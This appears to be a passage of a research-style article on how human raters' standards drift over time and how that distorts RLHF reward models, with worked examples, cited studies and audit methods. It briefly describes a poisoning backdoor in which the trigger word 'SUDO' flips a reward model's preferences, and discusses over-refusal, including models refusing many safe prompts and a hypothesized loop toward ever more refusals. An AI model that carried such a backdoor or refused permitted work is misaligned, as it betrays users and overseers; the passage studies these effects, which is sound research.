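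Both kinds of project have exceptions. If the guidelines don't cover the joke, neither label breaks a rule, and the change shows where a rule is needed. Descriptive projects can't treat every change as a new opinion. They recruit people to represent a wider population, and someone who has read thousands of insults at work may no longer judge as that population does. A label given out of fatigue isn't really an opinion. A descriptive project should therefore record changes that reflect public opinion and try to prevent those caused by the job.

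Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that differences between labels are useful information. Plank objects to the word "disagreement" because it implies that the views can't all be right, and prefers "human label variation" for cases where several labels are plausible. Plank still counts slips of attention as errors. Majority votes discard the variation, so Plank asks researchers to publish every individual label, along with details such as who gave it and the completion time. The argument is mainly about differences between people, but it extends naturally to one person at two times, who can reasonably change their mind about a joke just as two people can reasonably disagree about it.

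Telling variation from error is difficult. Plank considers it an important open challenge, and Aroyo and colleagues list it as unfinished work for DICES. Having raters label the same item twice can help, because a sincere view should usually produce the same label again, while a slip of attention is unlikely to recur. But a misunderstanding of the guidelines would also produce the same label, so repetition alone can't show that a rater is right.

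Many projects are neither clearly prescriptive nor clearly descriptive. Bai and colleagues let workers rely largely on their own intuitions about harm, as a descriptive project would, but used the answers to train a model toward a single standard. Röttger and colleagues warn that datasets from such projects neither capture a range of beliefs nor consistently reflect one. If a rater changes their mind, the project has no way to tell whether the new label is a mistake.

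*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) suggests having raters record the guidelines behind each label to make prescriptive labels easier to check. If a rater flagged the joke in June under a rule against demeaning stereotypes, a reviewer could look up whether they had applied that rule to similar jokes in January. The reviewer could see whether the rater had started using a different rule or was reading the same one more broadly.

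## What does drift do to a reward model?

Reward models usually learn from the responses and the raters' choices, without the date of each choice. If raters change their standard between January and June, training blends the two standards into one set of scores. How much this matters depends on what the project asked its raters to do. Some drift disappears when raters compare two responses, but other drift can reverse how the model ranks them.

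### What cancels in a comparison

For a prompt *x* and responses *A* and *B*, the formula for the Bradley–Terry model is

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where *r* is a response's score and *A* ≻ *B* means that the rater prefers *A*. Two responses with equal scores each win half the time, and a response that leads by one point wins 73% of the time.

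To find the scores, developers minimize a loss, which Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, write as

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here *y_w* is the response the rater chose and *y_l* is the one the rater rejected. The loss is 0.31 if the chosen response scores one point higher than the rejected one and 1.31 if it scores one point lower, so training raises the chosen response's score relative to the other's. When many raters compare the same two responses, the average loss is lowest if the predicted probability of choosing each response equals the share of raters who chose it. If 55% chose *A*, the loss is lowest when *A* scores 0.2 points higher.

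Suppose a rater values a response at its helpfulness *u*, minus its harm *h* multiplied by a weight *w*, minus an amount *s* for how strict the rater is in general. The difference between two responses is then

$$r_A - r_B = (u_A - u_B) - w\,(h_A - h_B)$$

Strictness drops out of the equation because it lowers both scores equally, so a rater who starts to see every response as half a point worse will make the same choices as before. But a rater who starts to give harm more weight may choose differently when the two responses differ in harm.

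Drift cancels exactly in a comparison only if it shifts both responses by the same amount, and range–frequency theory predicts that it often won't. When most items are mild, the gaps between mild responses should seem larger and the gaps between severe ones smaller. Raters would then choose more consistently between two mild responses and less consistently between two severe ones. They would still usually prefer the same response in each pair, but the reward model would learn different gaps between the responses' scores.

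A shift in raters' criterion changes yes/no labels, whereas in a comparison it cancels out because it applies to both responses. Suppose a rater calls a response harmful with probability σ(*h* − *c*), where *h* is the response's harm and *c* is the criterion, and two responses have harms of 1 and 0.2. If *c* falls from 1.2 to 0.7, raters flag the first response 57% of the time instead of 45%, and the second 38% of the time instead of 27%. A safety classifier that blocks any response raters are more likely than not to flag would then start blocking the first one. If the project had asked which response was more harmful, raters would have picked the first 69% of the time both before and after the shift.

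Comparison projects aren't fully protected from drift, because many of them include decisions that depend on a criterion. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the researchers left out comparisons in which a worker expressed only the weakest preference, so a change in what workers consider a weak preference would change which pairs enter the dataset. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) describes two more such decisions. Raters marked responses as safe or unsafe, and the team excluded any pair in which the rater preferred an unsafe response to a safe one. Raters also graded each preference, from "negligibly better" to "significantly better," and the training loss required larger score gaps for higher grades. If raters began to use "significantly better" more freely, the reward model would learn larger gaps even if every choice stayed the same.

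### Pooling two standards

Suppose response *A* has a helpfulness of 2 and a harm of 1, perhaps because it gives fuller but riskier advice, while *B* has a helpfulness of 1 and a harm of 0.2. In January, raters give harm and helpfulness equal weight. *A* is worth 2 − 1 = 1 and *B* is worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so raters choose *A* 55% of the time. By June, raters have doubled the weight they give harm. *A* is worth 2 − 2 = 0 and *B* is worth 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, so they choose *A* only 35% of the time.

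If the project pools equal numbers of labels from the two months, *A* wins 45% of the comparisons. The best-fitting scores put *B* ahead by about 0.19, as though raters had given harm a weight of 1.49, which none of them used. The January raters leaned toward *A* and the June raters clearly preferred *B*, so the model matches neither month's preferences. A test on held-out labels from the same mixture wouldn't reveal the problem, because *A* wins about 45% of those comparisons too.

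When developers train a language model against these scores, a small difference can become a large one. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, work through the usual training objective, which rewards high scores but penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point. At the ideal solution, a change of Δ*r* in the gap between two scores multiplies the odds of the favored response by

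$$e^{\Delta r/\lambda}$$

where *λ* is the strength of the penalty. Suppose *λ* is 0.1 and the starting model gives *A* and *B* equally often, and nothing else. Trained on January's scores, it would give *A* 88% of the time. Trained on the pooled scores, it would give *A* 13% of the time. The raters' choices moved by only 10 percentage points, from 55% to 45%. Real training rarely reaches the ideal solution, and a real model has far more than two possible responses, so this is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

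Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that sustained strain, for example from disturbing material, may cause raters to drift toward preferring responses that offer immediate emotional acknowledgment and unconditional validation. If a fifth of labels came from raters in this state, and they were 15 percentage points more likely to choose such a response, the rate across all labels would rise by 3 points. A rise from 50% to 53% would give these responses an advantage of 0.12. These numbers are illustrative, and the paper has no measurements from real preference data.

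### Drift that looks like a fact about topics

In the example so far, raters saw the same kinds of prompts in both months, but real projects often work through one topic at a time. Suppose 90% of the medical labels date from January and 90% of the cybersecurity labels date from June, and that pairs like *A* and *B* occur in both topics. Raters then choose *A* in 53% of the medical comparisons and 37% of the cybersecurity comparisons.

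A reward model's input includes the topic but not the date. It therefore fits the labels best by ranking *A* first for medical questions and *B* first for cybersecurity questions, as though harm had a weight of 1.1 in medicine and 1.9 in cybersecurity. But the raters treated the two topics identically in January, and did so again in June. A language model trained on the reward model's scores would become more cautious about cybersecurity than about medicine only because of the project's schedule.

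More labels on the same schedule would only increase the model's confidence in this false difference. The 10% of labels that break the pattern are evidence against the difference, but the model can't use that evidence without dates. If all the medical labels came from January and all the cybersecurity labels from June, even dates wouldn't help, because drift would produce the same labels as a real belief among raters that cybersecurity is more dangerous.

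Reward models seem to pick up incidental patterns of this kind. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined data used to train several popular reward models. When only one of two responses contained jargon, people had slightly favored it, choosing it 54.4% of the time. The researchers then rewrote responses to add jargon while changing as little else as possible. Four reward models trained on the data disagreed with the human majority on more than half of these pairs. When the researchers retrained models on extra examples in which the rewritten response was labeled as worse, average disagreement across jargon and four other features fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The training data therefore had some influence, though this doesn't prove that the slight preference in the original data caused the disagreement.

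A cue in the prompt can reverse a ranking. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes an attack that tampers with the training data so that the reward model prefers the worse response when the prompt contains a meaningless word, "SUDO." Drift is much less consistent than a deliberate attack, but a topic is a much more obvious cue than a single word.

The style of the responses can also act as a cue. If raters judge each new version of a model as it arrives, they label clumsy responses early on and polished ones later. If they also become stricter about all responses over that time, a reward model could wrongly learn to penalize harm more heavily in polished responses.

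### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but isn't an input to the reward model. This includes who the rater was, which instructions they followed and when they chose. The paper proves that when there is hidden context, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average probability of beating the others.

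The Borda count measures how often a response wins and depends little on how much is at stake. In the researchers' example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from students who mostly come from high-income families. These students slightly prefer not to read about grants for low-income students, and they outvote the few for whom the information matters enormously. Raters from different periods can outvote each other in the same way. Suppose 70% of a project's labels date from before its raters learned that a popular remedy damages the liver. If the early raters chose the response recommending the remedy 80% of the time, that response would win 56% of all comparisons even if every later rater rejected it.

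Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the average value of each response from choices alone, even with unlimited data. But the ranking is generally correct if the hidden context only adds random noise with the same distribution for every response. Drift in the weight raters give to harm breaks this condition because it lowers the scores of some responses more than others.

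The researchers tested their ideas on Anthropic's preference data, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They trained reward models on each part and on both together. Then they gave the models pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

| Training data | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
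|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model fell between the two standards, as the pooled example suggests. The comparison is an imperfect analogy for drift, because the two standards differed much more than a rater's standards in January and June normally would. The two kinds of label also came from different kinds of conversation, so the model could partly predict from the prompt which standard applied.

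To deal with hidden context, the researchers trained models to give each response a range of possible scores. A wide range suggests that raters judged such responses by conflicting standards. When one of these models ranked responses by the bottom of their ranges, it preferred the harmful response in 13.4% of the jailbreaks, down from 32.1%, and its accuracy on helpfulness stayed the same. This is a sensible precaution against jailbreaks, but it could make some drift worse. The bottom of the range reflects the strictest standard in the data, so if raters had become too strict, the method would reproduce that error.

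Later work tries to separate the standards instead of averaging them. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses the time each choice took to estimate the strength of the preference, which the choice alone doesn't show, assuming that people decide faster when their preference is stronger. However, raters also speed up with practice, as the people who labeled tweets over ten weeks did. Without a correction for this, the method could overestimate the strength of their later preferences.

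*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) trains a model to infer a person's standard from a few of their choices. The paper deals with differences between people, but the same method could in principle infer separate standards for one rater in January and in June. The project would still have to decide which standard to train the language model to meet.

### Why noise and drift need different remedies

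Suppose raters' choices don't drift, but a fraction *ε* of the labels flip at random, perhaps because raters press the wrong key. If the true probability of choosing *A* is *p*, the labels will show

$$\tilde{p} = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)$$

Randomly flipping labels moves every probability toward 50%, but never past it as long as fewer than half the labels flip. The table compares random flips with drift in the earlier example.

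| Labels | Comparisons *A* wins | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
| January's standard only | 55% | *A* |
| January's standard, 30% flipped at random | 52% | *A* |
| Half from January, half from June | 45% | *B* |
| The same mixture, "corrected" for 10% random flips | 44% | *B* |

The drift reverses the ranking by changing about a tenth of the labels, while the random flips change almost a third of them without affecting the ranking.

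Experiments agree that reward models tolerate a lot of random error. Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in four preference datasets, and reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy. As more labels flipped, the predicted probabilities gathered around 50%, as the formula says they should. (These percentages flatter the models a little. A model that falls to 79% of a peak accuracy of 70% is right only 55% of the time, which is close to guessing.)

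In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), replacing half of all ratings with random ones reduced accuracy on a standard test from 84.3% to 75.7%. The damage shrinks with enough data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained models on 300,000 comparisons, about a third of which were mislabeled. These models improved with more comparisons much as models trained on clean labels did, although the researchers suspect that the models need more comparisons for the noise to average out.

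Bad labels can damage a reward model without lowering its accuracy much, however. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) randomly swapped labels in Anthropic's data and found that a 10% swap rate lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses shrank much faster. It halved when 16% of labels were wrong for a small model and 33% for a larger one. A smaller gap gives the language model a weaker signal to learn from.

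Wu also tested errors concentrated in particular pairs. Swapping the labels of the 30% of pairs with the closest scores nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping the 30% with the widest gaps left it largely intact. Drift in raters' standards also mostly affects close decisions, but it would reverse only some of those labels. Wu reversed all of them, so the experiment probably overstates the effect of drift.

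The usual remedies for noise rely on errors in opposite directions canceling out. A project can collect more labels, take majority votes, or soften each label to limit the model's confidence in it. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that softening helps, and that a model also improved when the researchers reversed the labels of the 20% of pairs whose labels agreed least with other reward models' scores.

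None of this solves the problem in the example. With 100 labels, the project would estimate *A*'s share as 45%, give or take 5 points. With 10,000 labels, the margin would be half a point, and the model would be more confident in a ranking that January's raters would have rejected. A majority vote among June's raters would produce their answer more reliably. If a fifth of the labels came from June, a program that looks for suspicious labels might reverse the June labels and erase a change that the project may have wanted to keep.

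Adding raters may not reduce even the noise much if they share working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation makes an estimate less certain, but the shift that all the raters have in common would be the same even if they were fully independent.

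Some newer methods allow the error rate to vary between pairs. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate it from the length of the responses, how hard their text is to predict, and how close their scores are. If the estimated chance of a flip exceeds 50%, training can treat the label as reversed. Adding the label's date to these inputs would bring the method closer to a model of drift. But the method assumes that each label started as a true preference and was then corrupted. With drift, someone first has to decide whether January's or June's raters were right, and then the project should replace or discount the other group's labels.

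### Giving labels a date

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, add time to the Bradley–Terry model, so that the same response can have a different score in each period. Then they train on all the labels but give older ones less weight. A label from time *t* has the weight

$$\gamma^{\,T-t-1}$$

where *T* is the present and *γ* is a number slightly below 1. With a *γ* of 0.95, a label loses half its weight about every 14 steps. If the January and June labels in the example each covered 50 steps, June's would have 93% of the total weight, and *A*'s share would be 37% instead of 45%. The model would then come close to June's standard of 35%.

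The researchers tested this on Llama 2 with a method that trains a language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. In the experiment closest to harm rating, they took prompts and responses from Anthropic's harmlessness data and replaced the human choices with labels from an existing reward model, based on its helpfulness score at first and its safety score later. When preferences changed gradually, discounting old labels improved accuracy on the latest preferences by more than 10 percentage points over ordinary training. When the change was sudden, recent, and affected most pairs, the gain reached about 20 points in some experiments. When preferences did not change, the two methods did equally well.

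In a related experiment, opinions shifted from those of one country to those of another, and writing the date into the prompt made no meaningful difference. The researchers tested the model on a date later than any in its training data, so it would have had to extrapolate. Reward models may therefore need both dates and a design that takes time into account.

Tracking a moving standard also takes more data. In Son and colleagues' theoretical analysis, the upper bound on the error shrinks in proportion to the fourth root of the number of labels, whereas standard methods achieve the square root when preferences stay fixed. To halve the bound, a project would need 16 times as many labels if preferences drift and four times as many if they don't.

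These experiments simulated the drift, so they show that the method works if preferences change in this way, but not whether raters' preferences actually do. The method also assumes that the latest preferences are the right ones. This is reasonable when raters have learned something or public standards have moved, but not when raters are tired, numb to insults or stricter only because harmful responses have become rare. In those cases, discounting older labels would give more weight to worse labels.

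Relying on recent data has another drawback. *Llama 2* reports that one version of the model, trained only on responses from the version before it, got worse at writing rhyming poems. The team fixed this by bringing back good responses from all earlier versions. The problem came from the responses used for training, not from raters' standards, but old preference labels may similarly cover skills or dangers that recent ones don't.

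### When raters judge ever safer models

Developers keep collecting labels because a reward model trained on responses from one version of a chat model may judge the next version's responses poorly. For this reason, *Llama 2*'s raters worked in weekly batches on the latest versions. The resulting collection of more than 1.4 million comparisons reflects both any change in raters' standards and the changing quality of the responses.

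Over successive batches, raters more often marked their preference as "negligibly better" or "unsure." The paper connects this with the improving model, since two good responses are hard to tell apart. But the same trend would appear if raters had become harder to impress.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* raises a similar possibility. The paper measured how often workers preferred one model to another, and found smaller differences between some older models than a previous study had. Anthropic's researchers thought the main reason was a change in how the models generated text, but they speculated that the workers might also have changed, or might have come to expect more after talking mostly to better models.

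In theory, drift could reinforce itself over repeated rounds of data collection. A safer model produces fewer harmful responses, so raters widen their concept of harm, as people did in the prevalence experiments. The reward model then learns to penalize borderline responses, and the next language model refuses more borderline requests. Harmful responses become even rarer, and raters widen their concept again.

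Such a loop can stabilize. Suppose responses are spread evenly from severity 0 to 10, raters flag everything above 5, and training removes whatever they flag. The average severity falls from 5 to 2.5. If the raters' criterion falls a fifth as much as the average, it moves to 4.5, then to 4.45 after another round, and settles at about 4.44. But if raters flag everything worse than the current average, the criterion halves every round, from 5 to 2.5 to 1.25, until the model can say almost nothing. The loop's effect therefore depends on how closely raters' standards follow what they see, which nobody has measured for harm.

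Feedback could reverse the drift, as it reversed the widening in the dot experiments. If harm raters responded to corrections similarly, they would become more lenient as the model became safer. The reward model would then penalize harm less, harmful responses would become more common, and raters would become stricter again. The loop would limit itself, but some harmful responses would return.

| Step in the loop | Evidence |
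|---|---|
| Harmful responses become rare in raters' work | Plausible for ordinary conversations, but projects that collect attacks can keep them common |
| Raters widen "harmful" | Found for colors, faces and research proposals, but untested for language model responses |
| The reward model penalizes borderline responses more | Follows from the training loss if labels or weights change; tested only with simulated changes in preference |
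| The language model refuses more | Predicted by theory, but no experiment has traced refusals back to drifting raters |
| Refusals make harmful responses rarer still | Untested as part of a loop |

The early projects don't seem to have met the loop's first condition. About 95% of the comparisons in Anthropic's harmlessness data involved responses from the project's first model, and the weekly updates added no harmlessness comparisons. In *Llama 2*'s safety data, both responses were unsafe in 35% of pairs and one was unsafe in another 18%, so about 44% of all responses were unsafe. The share was this high because raters were deliberately trying to provoke unsafe responses. That figure combines all the batches, so the share may have fallen over time, but harmful responses were not rare overall.

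Current practice is harder to determine. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, found that Meta's later papers gave no comparable account of how the company used human preferences in training. Public projects increasingly mix human and AI judgments. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes preference data that people and language models curated together, and reports that some pairs were too ambiguous for even trained people to judge with confidence.

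*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) uses a fixed model instead of human raters to supply labels in each round, then retrains its preference model on all the labels collected so far. Pooling the labels is safe from drift because the labeling model doesn't change. If human raters supplied them, each round would add labels based on a different standard.

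The way a project collects labels could also break the loop. If raters only choose the more harmful of two responses, a uniformly stricter criterion affects both equally and doesn't change the choice, so the loop continues only if something else changes, such as raters giving more weight to harm. *Llama 2* used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, so raters didn't have to weigh one against the other within a single choice. Their weights could still drift within safety, for example between an insulting tone and dangerous information. If raters also judge helpfulness, those who see many needless refusals may start to prefer riskier answers.

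## Can an audit of preference data detect drift?

People who audit preference data usually see it as one large file after the raters have finished. They can check whether raters agreed, which topics the data covers and whether the labels look sensible. To detect drift, they would have to compare labels given to the same items at different times, and few datasets make this possible.

### What audits usually check

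Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, audited the Helpful and Harmless dataset, the comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic. As far as they knew, this was the first external audit of a preference dataset. Developers had already used the data to train more than 200 models.

The researchers began the audit by sorting the workers' attempts to provoke the model by topic. The ten categories included theft, privacy and irrelevant prompts, such as one asking whether time flows only forward. The researchers also counted words for groups of people. "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the harmlessness data, while "old" and "young" appeared more often in the helpfulness data.

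Next, the researchers trained small models to see what the models would learn from the data. GPT-2 refused 34% of safe test prompts when trained on the whole dataset, compared with 0.1% when trained only on the helpfulness data. When the researchers removed all prompts containing any of 50 identity terms, the rate was 23%.

Finally, they reread about 4,200 conversations in which a worker had picked one response as the less harmful. They found only 11.8% of the chosen responses acceptable, meaning that the model refused or explained why the request was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed to answer properly. The other 43.7% were harmful, and workers had chosen them because the alternative was worse.

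These are serious problems, but none of the checks would reveal drift. The counts of topics and identity terms come from the prompts, so they would be the same even if workers had become much stricter halfway through. The share of acceptable choices depends on what the model offered as well as on what workers preferred. The researchers also chose to accept the workers' own idea of harmlessness. They read each conversation only once, so they couldn't tell whether their own standard had changed over 4,200 conversations.

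Other audits measure agreement and gaps between groups. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) compared each rater's labels with the majority's in eight tasks. When labeling disgust in online comments, 27 of the 82 raters had a kappa below 0.3 with the majority. In a sentiment task, white raters averaged 0.42 and Black raters 0.37. But an average over a whole project can't distinguish lasting disagreement from drift. A rater who matched the majority closely for six months and poorly for the next six could get the same score as one who agreed moderately throughout.

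### Inferring what raters rewarded

Newer methods infer raters' reasons from their choices. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) uses a language model to propose principles that could explain the choices. It then groups similar principles, keeps one from each group, tests those on the data and discards the ones that do badly. The rest form a "constitution," which is scored by the share of the original choices that a language model reproduces when following it.

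Other methods produce long lists of features. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) uses a language model to suggest reasons for the choices in 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) gives each feature a weight. In the Helpful and Harmless data, "includes educational content" gets 0.283 and "implies a misunderstanding" gets −0.215.

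In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) extract features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a model's internal representation of text into parts that people can recognize. They find that Arena users tend to vote against refusals, often in favor of toxic answers. They also report that relabeling the harmful examples made a model trained on the data 37% safer without reducing its general performance.

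An auditor could run any of these methods separately on January's and June's labels and compare the results. *Seeing Through Preferences* (2026) similarly compares four sets of image preferences, sorting the principles from each into six broad factors.

If raters came to care more about dangerous information and less about tone, the weights of those features should change. If they became less able to tell good responses from bad ones, all the weights should shrink toward zero. But a uniform change in strictness cancels out when responses are compared, so no method based on comparisons could detect it.

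A change in the items can also look like drift in the raters. *What's In My Human Feedback?* distinguishes the preferences a dataset can measure from those that raters express. If the model used in June never writes rude responses, no pair from June will differ in rudeness, and a principle about rudeness will disappear from the constitution even if the raters dislike rudeness as much as ever. The auditor should therefore compare only features that varied in both periods.

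Attempts to make the principles more accurate could disguise drift. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) describes a procedure in which a language model is given the choices that a principle predicts incorrectly and adds conditions or exceptions to the principle. If the raters became stricter as the project moved from medical to cybersecurity prompts, the language model could add an exception for cybersecurity. The constitution would then reproduce more of the raters' choices, but drift would appear in it as a rule about topics, much as it would in a reward model.

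Small differences between two constitutions may also be due to chance. *Seeing Through Preferences* recovered between 12 and 86 principles per dataset, and in a set of 12, one principle is 8% of the total. An auditor could split the data at random several times, rather than by time, and run the same comparison to see how much the halves differ by chance.

### How a shared shift hides

Yes/no labels have the opposite weakness. A change in the raters' criterion affects them directly, but it looks like a change in the items. Suppose raters label 1,000 responses from an early model, of which 300 are harmful, 200 borderline and 500 harmless. They flag all the harmful responses and 25% of the borderline ones, for a total of 350, or 35% of all responses.

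A later model produces 100 harmful responses, 200 borderline and 700 harmless. If raters kept the same criterion, they would flag 15% of all responses. But harmful responses have become rarer, and the raters now flag 60% of the borderline ones, so they flag 22% overall. The flagged share falls by 13 percentage points instead of 20, and the developer underestimates the improvement by about a third.

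An auditor can't detect the mistake from the labels alone, because raters with an unchanged criterion would also have flagged 22% if the later model had produced 170 harmful responses instead of 100. Drift can also make the improvement look larger than it was. If corrections had made the raters more reluctant to flag responses, so that they flagged only 10% of borderline ones, the total would have been 12%.

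Agreement doesn't help much. The table assumes that two raters always agree on the clear cases and judge each borderline response independently.

| Labels | Responses flagged | Raters agree | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early model | 35% | 92.5% | 0.84 |
| Later model, same criterion | 15% | 92.5% | 0.71 |
| Later model, wider criterion | 22% | 90.4% | 0.72 |

Kappa falls when harmful responses become rare, whether or not the raters have drifted, and it is slightly higher for the raters who drifted than for those who didn't. If the two raters always flagged the same borderline responses, kappa would be 1 in all three rows.

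Real agreement scores can change much more for reasons unrelated to drift. In Ford and colleagues' study of harmful responses to text and images, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.94 for GPT-4o's responses and 0.28 for GPT-5's. Gwet's AC2, which is more reliable when most items get the same label, hardly changed, from 0.95 to 0.93.

### What relabeling can show

Asking new people to relabel the later responses can't establish drift by itself, because the new raters have their own criterion for harm, and any difference between the two groups may have existed from the start. The original raters flagged 22% of the later responses. New raters who flag 40% of borderline responses would flag 18% of the same set, which suggests that the original raters were too strict. New raters who flag 60% of borderline responses would match the original rate, so the auditor would find nothing wrong. Those who flag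 80% would flag 26% of the set, which suggests that the original raters were too lenient.

Relabeling responses from both periods works much better. The group that flags 40% of borderline responses would flag 38% of the early set and 18% of the later one, so it would find the true fall of 20 points. The original raters flagged 3 points less than this group at first and 4 points more later, a shift of 7 points, which is exactly how much drift inflated the later figure.

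The new raters must apply the same standard to both sets, so they should see the responses in a random mix without dates. If they worked through the early set first, harmful responses would become rarer partway through, and the new raters might drift as the original ones did. In any order, they would judge old texts by what the words mean now.

### Anchor items

A project that plans ahead can put unchanged items, called anchors, into the raters' work at intervals. In the example, a rater would flag 12 or 13 of 50 borderline anchors at first and about 30 later, a rise that is easy to detect. If the project drew the 50 anchors at random from the early responses instead, only about ten would be borderline, and the number flagged would rise by only three or four. Some clearly harmful and clearly harmless anchors are still useful, because they can reveal a fall in sensitivity.

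Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, developed an anchor method for companies that use a language model as a "judge" to score their product's answers. When the scores fall, either the product got worse or the judge changed, perhaps because its provider updated it without telling anyone. Li sets aside a fixed set of answers that people have labeled, and the current judge regularly rescores one of them. Changes to the product can't affect these answers or their human labels, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels shifts, the judge must have changed.

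The method keeps two running tests, one for the product and one for the judge. Each works like a series of bets that something has changed, and it raises an alarm when the winnings pass a set threshold. If nothing has changed, the bets are no better than fair, and the chance of ever turning $1 into $100 is at most 1%, however long the betting goes on. A team can therefore check the result after every answer without causing extra false alarms. A common alternative, which repeats an ordinary significance test on recent scores whenever a new one arrives, gave a false alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed.

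A changed judge also distorts the product's scores, so the product alarm may sound first. Li's rule therefore waits for a set number of items, called the guard window. The change counts as a judge change if the anchor alarm sounds before the window closes, and as a product change if it sounds later or not at all. In tests where Li replaced one version of a judge with another, the method identified the cause in all 60 runs. When Li gave the judge a stricter scoring prompt, the method was right in 110 of 120 runs with a window of 300 items, and in all 240 runs on a second task, scoring summaries.

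Human raters are harder to monitor in this way than language models, because a person who sees the same striking response every month will start to recognize it, while a model can score an anchor without any memory of having seen it. The project would need a large bank of anchors and could show each one to a rater only a few times.

Li's method also tests the average gap for each quality the judge scores. That average could stay the same if a rater became stricter about tone and more lenient about dangerous information, so a project should check its anchors separately for each kind of harm.

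A more serious problem is that Li assumes the product can't influence the judge, but it might influence human raters. If a safer model makes harmful responses rare and the raters widen their concept of harm as a result, both the product and the raters have changed. The anchors would correctly show the change in the raters, but the rule would return only the verdict "judge" and leave the product's improvement unreported.

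For human raters, estimating the size of the change would be more useful. If the anchors show that raters went from flagging 25% of borderline responses to flagging 60%, and the project knows roughly how many of the later responses are borderline, it can work out that the original criterion would have flagged 15% of those later responses. To learn whether the change was an improvement, the project also needs expert labels for the anchors.

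### Hidden repeats

Hidden repeats come from a rater's own earlier work, so they don't require a bank of anchors. The two raters in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* labeled two batches of 500 passages. In each batch, the researchers took 40 passages from early in the rater's order and showed them again later. They found no clear shift in either rater's labels across these 80 repeats.

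The repeated passages could not have revealed the study's most interesting change, a rise in one rater's "annoying" labels from 5.6% to 10.0% between the batches. Each passage seems to have been repeated only within its own batch, so the rater never labeled the same passage in both. Even if the repeats had spanned both batches, a rise of that size would have produced only three or four extra switches to "annoying" among 80 passages, fewer than the six needed for statistical significance when every switch goes the same way.

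The jump appears in a comparison of different passages, about 250 in the first batch and 400 in the second. Both batches had a similar mix of random passages and passages from revised papers, so the mix doesn't explain the jump. But by a rough calculation, chance would produce a difference this large about one time in 20.

In a later session with new passages from 2026 papers, the same rater's rate fell to 5.0%, while the other rater's, which had been steady at about 11.5%, rose to 17.9%. The rise matches that rater's impression that the phrase became more annoying with exposure. But the later set also included passages written by GPT models, and comparison with them may have affected both raters.

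Some datasets contain repeats by accident. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found them in PRISM, a collection of people's scores for chatbot replies. One person scored the same polite answer to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. An accurate explanation of geocaching's rules received both an 89 and a 15. The paper treats such scores as evidence that the person had no real preference. With this much noise, an auditor would need many dated repeats to detect drift.

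### Label rates and rater severity

Even if no rater labels the same item twice, an auditor can test whether labels depend on when raters gave them. This works best if raters see the same items in different orders, because the auditor can then compare early and late labels of the same item.

In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, each rater read the passages in a separate random order. The researchers estimated how the odds of an "annoying" label changed from a rater's first passage to the last, allowing for the type of paper. For the rater whose rate jumped, the odds were 2.5 times as high at the end, but this change was not significant at the usual 0.05 level (*p* = 0.07). For the other rater, the odds at the end were 0.9 times those at the start.

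If every item gets one label, the auditor can only control for what the project recorded about the item, such as its topic and the version of the model that wrote it. This is a weak control when the model keeps improving. A project could instead save a large set of responses from the early model and mix some unused ones into each month's work. Raters would never see the same response twice, so memory of their earlier labels couldn't affect the results.

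The disadvantage is that most of the saved responses would be clear cases. In the earlier example, the wider criterion would raise the share of early-model responses that raters flag from 35% to 42%. Distinguishing this rise from chance would take about 400 labels in each period, many more than with borderline anchors.

Educational testing has a similar problem when examiners grade essays for days or weeks, and researchers there have extended Rasch models to let an examiner's severity change. For yes/no labels, the simplest version is

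$$\ln\frac{P_{ijt}}{1-P_{ijt}} = \theta_i - \alpha_{jt}$$

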